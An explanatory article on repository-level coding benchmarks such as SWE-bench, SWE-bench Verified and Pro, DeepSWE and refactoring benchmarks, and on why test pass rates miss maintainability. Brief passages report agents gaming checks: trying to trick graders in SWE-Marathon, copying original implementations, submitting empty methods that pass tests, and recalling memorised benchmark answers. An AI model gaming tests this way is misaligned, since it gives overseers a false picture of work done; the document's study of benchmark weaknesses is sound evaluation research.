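# Repository-level coding benchmarks and the measurement of maintainability

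## What passing tests shows, and what maintainability means

Repository-level coding benchmarks are standardised evaluations of AI systems that write software. Researchers give a system a whole software project and a typical programming task, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or reorganising existing code, and then count how many such tasks it solves. In most of these benchmarks, a task counts as solved if the project's automated tests pass afterwards. Critics object that the percentage of tasks solved leaves out much of what programmers mean by good code. It doesn't measure whether the people who run the project would accept the change, or how hard the new code will be to change later.

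### How a test-graded task runs

A repository holds a project's files and a record of the changes made to them. Many open-source projects keep theirs on the website GitHub, where users can open an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a feature. To address an issue, a programmer writes a patch, a set of changes to the repository's files, and submits it as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, reviews the pull request and merges it, asks for changes or rejects it.

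Sizable projects usually also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that call the project's code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test for a function that adds sales tax might supply a price of 100 and a rate of 20 per cent, and fail unless the function returns 120. Programmers rerun the suite after each change, mainly to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

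In this field, an agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that many later benchmarks follow. The builders look for a merged pull request that resolved an issue and changed the tests. They restore the repository to its state before the merge. The agent receives this older code and the text of the issue, but neither the human solution (the reference patch) nor the new tests. It works until it finishes or reaches a set limit. For instance, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) capped each run at 250 steps and three dollars. A grading script then applies the agent's patch to the code and runs the tests.

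Those tests come in two kinds. Suppose the issue is a bug in how a program reads dates. The builders run the test suite on the code before and after the human fix. Two tests fail before the fix and pass after it. These are fail-to-pass tests, which check that the bug is gone. Another fifty tests pass both times. These are pass-to-pass tests, which check that nothing else has broken. Four attempts at the task might score as follows.

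| Attempt | Fail-to-pass (of 2) | Pass-to-pass (of 50) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 50 | Not solved |
| Fixes half the bug | 1 | 50 | Not solved |
| Fixes the bug, breaks another feature | 2 | 49 | Not solved |
| Fixes the bug, breaks nothing | 2 | 50 | Solved |

An agent that does nothing passes 50 of the 52 tests, or 96 per cent, which is a good reason for the usual rule that a patch must pass all of them. The pass rate, which some papers call the resolve rate, is the share of tasks on which the agent's patch passes every test. An agent that solves 130 of 200 tasks has a pass rate of 65 per cent.

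Tests can pass a faulty patch (a false positive), perhaps because no test covers the input that breaks it. They can also fail a sound patch (a false negative), perhaps because a test requires an exact error message that the issue never mentioned. Better tests would reduce both errors, but grading would still depend only on how the code behaves, because nobody reads the patch. This mattered less when agents failed most tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) points out that once nearly every model passes, the tests no longer separate better code from worse.

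### Maintainability and technical debt

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for describing software quality, defines maintainability as the capability "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". Modifications include corrections, improvements, and adaptations to a new environment or new requirements. The standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) reproduces unaltered, lists maintainability as one of nine quality characteristics. Tests mostly measure whether the software gives accurate results, which falls under a separate characteristic, functional suitability.

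The standard splits maintainability into five parts. Modularity limits how much a change to one component affects the others. In a modular online shop, for example, adding a tax rule should not require anyone to edit the search page. Reusability means that a piece of code can be used in more than one system, or as material for building another. Analysability means that people can judge what an intended change will affect, trace a failure to its cause, and find the parts that need to change. Modifiability means that people can alter the code efficiently without adding defects or lowering its quality, and the standard notes that modularity and analysability can both influence this. Testability means that someone can design and run an objective test of whether the product meets a requirement.

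Maintainability is the only one of the nine characteristics for which the standard lists no significant influence on a product's primary users. It affects the people who maintain the system. A customer of the online shop cannot tell whether its code is tidy, and a test that compares outputs with expected outputs checks mostly what a customer could observe.

The standard also allows maintainability to mean either a property of the product itself, which someone might look for by inspecting the code, or the experience maintainers have when they try to change it. A benchmark can assess the first by examining the patch, but assessing the second requires a person or agent to make the next change.

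Programmers more often discuss this as technical debt. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on a financial program. Cunningham wrote that immature code may work well and fully satisfy the customer, but too much of it leaves a program that nobody can master. He compared the practice to borrowing: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. Until they do, the time they spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest. *Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) gives the example of a feature that would take four days in a clearly organised program but takes six in a confusing one, where the two extra days are the interest.

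Many people have since taken the debt metaphor to mean writing bad code in a hurry and promising to clean it up later. Cunningham rejected this reading in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video. By debt he meant the gap between the understanding a program embodies and what its programmers have learned since writing it. They repay it by refactoring, or reorganising the code without changing what it does, which is possible only if the code was clean enough to begin with. On either reading, the debt makes later work harder, but a benchmark task that ends when the first patch passes includes none of that later work.

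### Static metrics and LLM judges

The oldest way to quantify maintainability is with static metrics, which tools compute from the text of the code without running it. Three of them recur throughout the literature on agent-written code.

McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, proposed cyclomatic complexity as a better guide than length to whether part of a program had become too complicated to test. McCabe observed that a 50-line program of 25 consecutive IF statements may have 33.5 million paths through it. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths, a minimal set that can be combined to produce all the others. The calculation uses a graph with a node for each block of code and an arrow for each possible move from one block to another. If the graph has *e* arrows, *n* nodes and *p* separate pieces (one, for a single function), the complexity is *e* − *n* + 2*p*. For ordinary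 code, this equals the number of conditions plus one.

Take a function that sets the price of a museum ticket:

```python
def ticket_price(age, is_member, weekend):
    if is_member and age >= 65:
        return 0
    if weekend:
        return 15
    return 10
```

It contains three conditions: whether the visitor is a member, whether the visitor is 65 or over, and whether it is the weekend. The two halves of the "and" count separately because the programmer could have written them as one IF inside another. Adding one to the three conditions gives 4. The graph gives the same answer. It has seven nodes, one for each condition, one for each of the three return lines, and one for the exit. It has nine arrows, two leaving each condition and one leaving each return line, so the result is 9 − 7 + 2 = 4.

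Adding ten lines without a branch would leave that figure at 4. McCabe had programmers split up or redo any module that scored above 10, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical". He made an exception for long lists of alternative cases. Some early evidence supported the measure. Among 24 troublesome subroutines from a graphics system, several of which scored above 30, the ranking by complexity closely matched the project members' ranking by reliability.

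Halstead volume, from a 1977 book by Maurice Halstead, measures how much code a reader has to take in. The first step is to divide a program into operators (keywords, punctuation, symbols such as +) and operands (names and literal values), according to SciTools' documentation, *Halstead*. Lecture notes from Cal Poly Humboldt give the formula as *N* log₂ *n*, where *N* is the total number of operators and operands and *n* is the number of distinct ones. The line `return total >= 50` has two operators and two operands, all different, so its volume is 4 × log₂ 4 = 8.

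The Maintainability Index combines both measures with the number of lines. Microsoft's *Code metrics*, which documents the version in the programming tool Visual Studio, gives the formula as

171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*,

where *V* is the Halstead volume, *C* the cyclomatic complexity and *L* the number of lines. The tool then rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. It marks code below 10 in red, code from 10 to 19 in yellow and everything else in green.

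In *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, van Deursen (2014) explains where the odd constants come from. In the early 1990s Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister had engineers rate the maintainability of a number of Hewlett-Packard systems from 1 to 100. The systems were written in C and Pascal and ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 lines. Oman and Hagemeister calculated 40 metrics for each system and used regression to find the combination that best fitted the ratings. Toolmakers have carried the coefficients over to modern languages without refitting them.

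Van Deursen mainly objects that all the index's ingredients rise with the size of the code, so the index is a roundabout way of counting lines. In the formula, doubling a function's complexity from 4 to 8 lowers its rescaled score by about half a point, while doubling its length lowers the score by 6.6 points before any change in Halstead volume. Van Deursen also cites a 2012 study of one application that four companies had each built independently, which found that researchers had overrated sophisticated maintenance metrics and underrated plain size. Kadam cites a more recent comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, in which complexity metrics provided little information after the researchers controlled for size.

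Benchmark designers have two other ways to grade what tests leave out. A structural check is an automatic test of how code is organised, for example one that fails if a patch copies a function already in the repository. It gives the same result every time, but someone has to write it in advance for each task. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the code and a set of written criteria and returns a grade. It can assess criteria that no one knows how to script, such as whether names are clear, but its grades may be unreliable. In one evaluation that Kadam reports, judges' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java code and 0.02 for Python, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In another, every judge's scores changed after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments.

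### The case against pass rates

Imagine that the online shop wants free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and that three parts of the program need to apply the rule: the checkout page, the confirmation email and the invoice. Two agents each submit a patch. The first agent writes the rule out in all three places, as `total >= 50` in the checkout and the email and as `total > 49.99` in the invoice. The second agent states it once,

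```python
def ships_free(total):
    return total >= 50
```

and has the three parts of the program call this function. The tests try orders of £30, £50 and £80. Both patches pass all of them.

Six months later the shop raises the threshold to £60. This requires changing one number in the second patch but three in the first, where a programmer who searches the repository for "50" will find only two. If the invoice keeps the old rule, a customer who spends £55 pays for delivery at the checkout but receives an invoice that shows no delivery charge.

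The general argument has three premises.

1. A test suite samples the behaviour of a patch: it tries a limited set of inputs, at the moment when the agent hands the patch in.
2. Two patches can behave alike on all of those inputs and still differ in what the next change will cost.
3. A pass rate depends on the test results and on nothing else.

A pass rate therefore gives two such patches the same score and cannot rank them by maintainability. The shop example shows that the second premise can hold, and Patel and colleagues report a case from their own experiments. A human and an agent had each written the same piece of a program, and both versions passed the tests. An agent then made the same further change to each version, and only the result built on the human's code passed.

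Static metrics would not settle which patch in the shop example is more maintainable. If each of the three parts contains a single branch, each has a cyclomatic complexity of 2, and the first patch, which repeats the rule, totals 6. The second patch has the same three branches plus a function with none, so it totals 7. The first patch therefore has a lower total but a higher average per function, at 2 against 1.75, and neither figure measures the repetition.

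Patches that deserve different grades can therefore have the same pass rate. How often this happens and whether it changes the ranking of agents are empirical questions. If agents that pass more tests also tend to write code that is easier to extend, the pass rate would be a useful guide to maintainability even though it measures something else.

### The reply: test for longer

Someone could accept all three premises and still want to grade code with tests. The forgotten invoice is wrong, and a test written for the new £60 rule would catch it. They could argue that if poor structure matters, it will eventually cause someone's change to fail a test. On this view, the mistake is stopping after one patch, and the remedy is more tests over a longer stretch of work. Patel and colleagues describe a benchmark, SWE-CI, that takes this approach. It follows a series of edits to the same code and uses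 later pass rates as evidence of how well the early decisions served.

The reply has considerable merit because it doesn't require anyone to agree on what good structure looks like or to trust a formula fitted to Hewlett-Packard's programs. It also fits the ISO definition, which makes the absence of new defects part of modifiability.

It fits less well with the word "efficiency" in the same definition. A careful programmer, or a capable agent, will find all three copies of the delivery rule, and the tests will pass. The pass rate doesn't reflect the extra hour this took, though that hour is what Cunningham and Fowler mean by interest. A cap on steps or spending partly helps, because an agent that uses up its allowance searching for copies may fail the task. With a generous cap, the researchers would have to record effort separately.

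Longer testing also does not show why a later change failed. The first agent's invoice rule differs from the other two in behaviour as well as position: once the shop introduces percentage discounts, an unrounded total of £49.995 qualifies for free delivery only on the invoice. A sharper test on the first day would have exposed that difference, but no behavioural test at that stage could have exposed the repetition. If later work fails more often on top of some patches than others, the cause may be hidden differences in behaviour, poor structure, or both. Stronger initial tests would catch the differences in behaviour, while detecting poor structure requires a check on structure or a longer trial.

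## SWE-bench and its successors: grading by tests

### From pull requests to tasks

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of real projects. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects and kept 2,294. They selected pull requests that changed the project's tests, because a programmer who edits the tests has probably added one for the issue being fixed. They then discarded any pull request for which no test went from failing to passing, or whose code would not install and run.

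On average, the issue in a task is 195 words long and the repository has 438,000 lines, of which the reference patch changes about 33, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. A typical task has about 50 tests for features that already worked, but far fewer for the issue itself. In 60 per cent of tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the agent has fixed the issue.

A patch in the wrong format fails before any test runs, and this happened often in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and some files found by keyword search, and the model wrote its patch in a single response rather than working as an agent. Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best score, but it solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks, and more than half of its patches could not be applied.

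### One task from issue to verdict

Sphinx is a program that generates documentation from the comments in Python code. The task sphinx-8713 begins with a report that one of Sphinx's extensions wrongly formatted sections headed "Other Parameters" when the `napoleon_use_param` setting was on. The report pointed to the suspect code and included an example that reproduced the error.

Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained, along with the full contents of the files that the human programmer had edited. SWE-Llama edited the right function but left out a check of the setting, so its version formatted the section as if the setting were always on. The human fix checks the setting and formats the section accordingly, as a neighbouring function already did for ordinary parameters.

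This would probably have satisfied the person who filed the issue, but it would have changed the documentation for everyone who kept the setting off. A hidden test generates documentation with the setting off and compares it with the expected text. That test failed, so the task counted as unsolved.

Jimenez and colleagues also read 11 of the models' patches and found habits that the tests did not penalise. The models wrote primitive Python, made little use of the rest of the codebase, and paid little attention to the project's style. Many of the human patches improved the structure of the code and guarded against future issues. The paper warns that testing alone is not enough, since generated code is often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code. Eleven patches by the weak models of 2023 are little evidence about current agents, but criticism of pass rates dates back to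 the original SWE-bench paper.

### SWE-bench Verified

Many SWE-bench tasks turned out to be unfair. In August 2024 OpenAI and the original team released a cleaned-up selection of 500, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague to be a fair assignment and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. If any of the three gave a 2 or a 3, OpenAI dropped the task.

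This strict rule, together with a few other objections, removed 68.3 per cent of the sample. Vague issues affected 38.3 per cent of tasks and unfair tests 61.1 per cent. Roughly 540 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many of the long ones as it could and filled the remaining places at random.

GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 16 per cent on the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on Verified. The reviewers had apparently removed impossible tasks rather than merely hard ones. When OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need for each, it found that scores had risen within the groups too, most clearly among the shorter tasks. Verified was still not a demanding set, as developers estimated that 196 of its 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

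### Tests that reject good patches and tests that accept bad ones

OpenAI's example of an unfair test comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether there was a reason. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test passes only if the function warns, in the project's own wording, that the setting is unused and will be removed in a later version. The programmers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent never sees. Tests this narrow produce false negatives because they reject reasonable solutions.

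A test can also be too weak. OpenAI presents a task from the algebra library SymPy as a model of good design. The function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the new test checks that it now gives the right answer for that expression. A reviewer gave the test the best possible rating because every valid solution would pass it. But a patch that returned a stored answer for that one expression and left the bug in place for others would also pass.

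SWE-bench Verified protected much better against narrow tests, which reject valid solutions, than against weak tests, which accept faulty ones. Its reviewers rated every task for narrow tests, but could report a test that was easy to cheat only in a general comment box. Narrow tests make agents look worse than they are and weak tests make them look better, so removing only the narrow tests raises the pass rate without necessarily making it more accurate. Weak tests are the greater worry for maintainability, because the defects they miss stay in the code for later programmers to find.

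### How Verified wore out

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best result had risen slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. By 1 September 2026 the leading system had reached 97.00 per cent, according to Kadam.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In 26, they checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention, and the remaining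 seven had other faults.

One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is that a companion program, which draws diagrams of code, ignores type annotations on variables. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. An agent that fixes the diagrams but gives its helper a different name, or writes no helper at all, fails as soon as the tests start.

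In another SymPy task, one of the 26, the original pull request fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only the third issue, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described issue and then fail the tests for the other two.

Three developers had checked each of these tasks in 2024 and did not find enough wrong to exclude it. Reviewers who have the human solution in mind can easily miss that a test is too narrow, and the problem becomes obvious only after many sound attempts have failed.

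OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent fault rate does not apply to Verified as a whole. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the full set. This selection also excluded the tasks that models pass easily, where weak tests would be most likely to turn up. OpenAI's figures therefore give a minimum for false negatives and no estimate of false positives.

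#### Contamination

The second problem was contamination, where a model's training data includes a benchmark's problems or solutions. All the tasks in SWE-bench come from public repositories, and companies train models on public code. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues had looked for signs of contamination by comparing models' results on tasks from before and after the start of that year. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87 per cent of the older tasks and 4.23 per cent of the newer ones. Most of the other models showed similarly small gaps, which the team found encouraging.

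In a later, more direct test, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the task description, the reference patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of getting details from each model. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself, and staff then read the transcripts that OpenAI published.

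All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks from memory. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change and its line numbers from only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code that the reference patch deleted. GPT-5.2 had also solved, in ordinary use, 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a setting in about version 4.1.

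These are examples of recall, and OpenAI did not calculate how many percentage points recall adds to a score. The audit allows a rough check. If the 82 faulty tasks were truly impossible, no system could legitimately score above 83.6 per cent. A system that scores 97 per cent fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of those passes may reflect skill, because a capable agent can sometimes guess what a project's programmers would have called a function. Guessing an unannounced name or an exact warning message dozens of times is less plausible, and recall would easily explain it. Either way, the 13 points above that limit measure something other than the ability to fix a described bug. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

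### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) aimed to make the tasks harder, keep them out of training data and repair the tests.

SWE-bench Pro excludes changes of ten lines or fewer to make its tasks harder. Its average reference patch changes 107 lines across four files. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require a change to only one or two lines.

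Deng and colleagues relied on copyleft licences and secrecy to limit contamination. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three groups. The first two groups, 731 public tasks and 858 that Scale AI keeps private, come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The researchers expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. Scale AI is holding back the 858 tasks so that it can later check whether models have become suspiciously good at the public ones. The other 276 tasks come from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups. It publishes scores on these tasks but not the code.

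The team ran the human solution several times to weed out tests with inconsistent results, and reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. For each task, the team also gave the agent a list of requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, the names of the classes and functions that the tests will call. With this information, the agent in the Pylint task would have known to write a function called `get_annotation`.

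In September 2025 the best model on the public tasks was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 43.6 per cent. Scores were much lower on the start-ups' code, falling from 41.8 to 15.7 per cent for GPT-5 and from 42.7 to 9.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of commercial codebases. A drop would also be expected if the models had seen some of the public projects in training, and the two sets differ in too many ways to separate the explanations. OpenAI ran its memory test on Pro and found some contamination, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a whole reference patch.

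Deciding what functions a program should have, and what to call them, is a large part of designing it. An agent that receives the lists of names in advance therefore makes fewer design decisions, good or bad. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real assignments are often vaguer, and suggest that running the benchmark without the requirements could also be interesting.

### DeepSWE

In May 2026, a start-up called Datacurve addressed the same problems differently with DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks in 91 active open-source repositories. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so no merged pull request exists for a model to memorise. The agents also work without internet access. *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, counts 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and five each in JavaScript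 and Rust.

SWE-bench uses tests that a programmer wrote for one particular solution, which is why many depend on its details. Datacurve instead wrote a checking program, or verifier, for each task. The verifier checks only what the finished software does, so an agent can organise its code and name its functions as it likes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*, a page of statistics on the benchmark, notes that the agent never sees the verifier.

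According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the top models had similar scores on Pro. On DeepSWE, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 70 per cent, 16 points ahead of the next model. Each agent attempts every task four times, which reduces the effect of luck between runs, but DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, and a different set of 113 could move a score of 70 per cent by as much as 8 points either way. The 16-point lead is probably real, but a lead of three or four points could easily be chance.

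### From single issues to whole assignments

Other benchmarks set longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, but an attempt uses an average of 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In June 2026 the leading agents solved fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks. The designers had reviewed the tests with cheating in mind, but in 13.8 per cent of attempts an agent still tried to trick the checking software or avoid the intended work, which makes any weakness in the tests more serious.

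In NL2Repo-Bench, the agent builds a whole repository from a natural-language description. It has no existing code to search and no earlier features to break, so pass-to-pass tests have no role. The agent makes every structural decision, including how to divide the code into files. The tests can call only the parts of the program that the description specifies, so the organization of the code behind them doesn't affect the result.

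*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, November 2026) also makes the agent find out what it is supposed to build. It contains 101 assignments in 101 real repositories. Each assignment takes place in a simulated company with 26 colleagues who have different knowledge and responsibilities. The agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours. The rest of the requirements are scattered through documents, chat records and the memories of, on average, six colleagues, who are played by another language model. The agent has to ask them, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and finish with a handover note. On average, the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files, roughly ninety times the length of a typical SWE-bench patch. Cornelißen (2026) describes the set-up in detail in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*.

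Xuan reports two scores. One is the share of fail-to-pass tests that an agent's code passes, which gives credit for partial work. The other is the share of assignments it fully completes, meaning that all of an assignment's tests pass. The best three of the 11 models scored as follows.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed (of 101) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 |
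| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 |

An all-or-nothing rule always produces a gap of this kind. Suppose each assignment had five or six equally difficult parts, and an agent got each part right 63 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would complete about 8 per cent of assignments, close to GPT-6 Astra's result.

A further experiment shows that this simple model is wrong. Xuan gave two of the agents all the requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra's share of passed tests rose to almost 79 per cent. Under the same assumptions, its share of completed assignments should have risen to about 27 per cent, but it stayed at eight per cent. The agent had failed many individual tests because it lacked information, but almost every assignment also contained something that it failed to build correctly even with full instructions.

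The records of Claude Opus 5.5 give some idea of what went wrong. The model usually directed its first question to the right colleague but obtained only 64 per cent of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56 per cent concerned one that the agent already had. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. Cornelißen points out that this analysis covers one model and relies on another to classify its behaviour, and that nobody has checked whether human colleagues would respond as the simulated ones do.

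### What the tests still leave out

The newer designs are difficult enough for now, but scores on Verified rose from 33 to 97 per cent in about two years, and nothing suggests that longer tasks will stay difficult indefinitely. Their protection against contamination may also weaken with age. The SWE-CoWork team has put its code and data on GitHub, so future models may well be trained on them. Scale AI's private tasks should stay uncontaminated for longer, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

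The progress on faulty tests is more lasting, but it does not help measure maintainability and in one respect makes measuring it harder. The Pylint test that required `get_annotation` was unfair because nobody had told the agent about the function. But the test also happened to check structure, since it required the agent to put a piece of logic in a separate function that other code could use. Datacurve's verifiers remove that kind of unfairness by ignoring structure, so the repeated delivery rule from the online shop would pass on DeepSWE as easily as on SWE-bench.

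The structure of an agent's code can matter more in longer assignments, because an agent that writes 3,000 lines has to build on its own earlier work. Careless code from the first hour could cause failures in the seventh. Some of the incomplete assignments in SWE-CoWork may have failed for this reason, but the scores are not enough to confirm it. Xuan traces failures to requirements that the agent missed, forgot or implemented wrongly, and does not examine whether the state of the code contributed. The agent's work also ends at the handover note, so no second programmer, human or artificial, has to work on the code it leaves behind.

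These pass rates also don't measure whether maintainers would accept the code. The research organisation METR has asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that pass the tests, and the FrontierCode benchmark grades patches by maintainers' criteria. Both depend on human judgement about each project, which is slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper option is to define good structure for each task in advance and write a program that checks for it.

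## Refactoring benchmarks and Needle in the Repo: checking structure automatically

### Why tests cannot grade a refactoring

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, such as by splitting a long function in two, moving a function to a more suitable file, or replacing three copies of a rule with one. Tests can show that a refactoring broke nothing, but they can't show that it happened, because the code already passed them and an agent that changes nothing will pass them too. Fail-to-pass tests prevent this in an ordinary SWE-bench task, but a pure refactoring adds no new behaviour for them to check.

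Agents can also avoid the work in less obvious ways. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to move whole repositories to a different set of technologies, and points out that an agent can make the tests pass by copying the original implementation. Daniel Vaughan's article about the benchmark, also titled *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), reports that only 5.4 per cent of 520 runs produced a fully accepted solution. Thirteen of the 20 tasks were not solved by any of the eight models, even though these included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

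### How a structural check works

Suppose the online shop's programmer asks an agent to move the delivery rule, `ships_free`, from `checkout.py` to a new file, `delivery.py`. Searching the files for the name would be a poor check, because the name might also appear in a comment. A better check first parses each file into a syntax tree, which represents the code by its grammar. A function definition becomes a node that records the function's name and parameters, with further nodes below it for the statements in its body. Spacing and comments disappear. Python comes with a parser, so the check needs only a few lines:

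```python
import ast

def defines(path, name):
    tree = ast.parse(open(path).read())
    return any(isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef) and node.name == name
               for node in ast.walk(tree))

assert defines("delivery.py", "ships_free")
assert not defines("checkout.py", "ships_free")
```

The last two lines fail unless the function is in the new file and gone from the old one. Another loop would confirm that the agent updated every caller by failing if any other file still imported `ships_free` from `checkout`.

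None of these structural checks runs the function, so an agent could pass them with a version of `ships_free` that gives every customer free delivery. A grader needs behaviour tests as well.

### RefactorBench

Gautam, Garg and colleagues (2025) wrote checks of this kind for *RefactorBench*, a set of 100 tasks in nine popular Python repositories. They had GPT-4o read the code and suggest refactorings, and kept those that would affect several files. Experienced programmers then wrote a reference solution and an average of 6.5 checks for each task. Each solution changes between two and 31 files. Each task has three versions of the instructions: a vague one, a short but complete one (the base version), and a longer one that names the files to edit.

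One task concerns Scrapy, a program for collecting data from websites. Its `gunzip` function, which decompresses data, takes the data and a size limit as separate parameters. The agent has to bundle the two into a new class, `GunzipParams`, and update every use of the function. Nine checks test whether the class exists and stores both values, whether `gunzip` takes a single parameter of the new type, and whether particular files import the class and use it.

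Some of these checks are stricter than the instructions. Many Python programmers would write `GunzipParams` as a dataclass, which stores the values automatically, but this would fail because the check requires explicit assignments. Creating the object inside the call, as in `gunzip(GunzipParams(data, limit))`, would also fail because the check accepts only a variable in that position. It doesn't examine what the variable contains, however, so an old-style call such as `gunzip(data, max_size=limit)` passes. RefactorBench also runs no behaviour tests (Thillen, Mündler et al., *CodeTaste*, 2026), so an agent could break Scrapy and still pass.

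In March 2025, GPT-4 solved 12 per cent of the tasks with vague instructions and 27 per cent with detailed ones. The paper gives its score with the base instructions as 22 per cent in one place and 18 per cent in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 35 per cent with detailed instructions. A proficient human developer given the base instructions and five minutes per task solved 87 per cent.

Models have since come close to that figure. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) ran several mid-tier models in September 2026, some with a search tool that indexes the repository in complete units such as functions.

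| Model and set-up | Base instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2025) | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-flash (September 2026) | 59% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-flash with search | 74% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with search | not tested | 89% |
| Human developer, five minutes a task | 87% | not tested |

The agent's score of 74 per cent is the fair one to compare with the developer's, since both worked from the base instructions. Ben Amor and colleagues ran each set-up once and left out the strongest models to save money, so the current best score is probably higher. In their exploratory runs, about half of the failures were incomplete changes, where the agent missed a file or two or left a broken import.

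No set-up solved the `gunzip` task or four others. Ben Amor and colleagues attribute the `gunzip` failures to an incomplete change in Scrapy's spider, the component that visits websites. But one of the checks that reject an object created inside the call applies to the spider, so the agents may have made a correct change in a form that the check rejects.

### SWE-Refactor

*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) checks both behaviour and structure. Its 1,099 tasks are refactorings that developers made in 18 Java projects. The team found them with RefactoringMiner, a program that identifies refactorings by comparing syntax trees from before and after a change. They discarded changes that also fixed bugs or added features, and code that the project's tests never ran. Of the tasks, 922 involve a single operation, such as extracting part of a method (Java's term for a function inside a class)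 into a new one. The other 177 combine two operations, such as extracting a method and moving it to another class.

The model is given a method to refactor and the operation to perform. Its code must compile and pass the project's tests, and RefactoringMiner must then detect the requested operation.

DeepSeek-V3 produced code that compiled and passed the tests on 554 tasks, but only 457 of those solutions contained the requested refactoring. The other 97 would have counted as successes if only the tests had been used. RefactoringMiner overlooks about 6 per cent of real refactorings, so perhaps 30 of the 97 were sound, but that still leaves more than a tenth of the test-passing solutions without the refactoring. In a separate experiment, in which one model wrote code and another reviewed it, Xu and colleagues found that some of the remaining failures were empty methods that compiled and passed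 the tests.

DeepSeek-V3's overall success rate in February 2026 was 41.6 per cent. GPT-5.1-Codex, working as an agent with access to the whole repository, solved 151 of 200 sampled tasks. It succeeded on 138 of 167 single operations but only 13 of 33 combined ones. When it failed on the combined ones, it had usually done only part of the refactoring or performed a different one. There is no human baseline.

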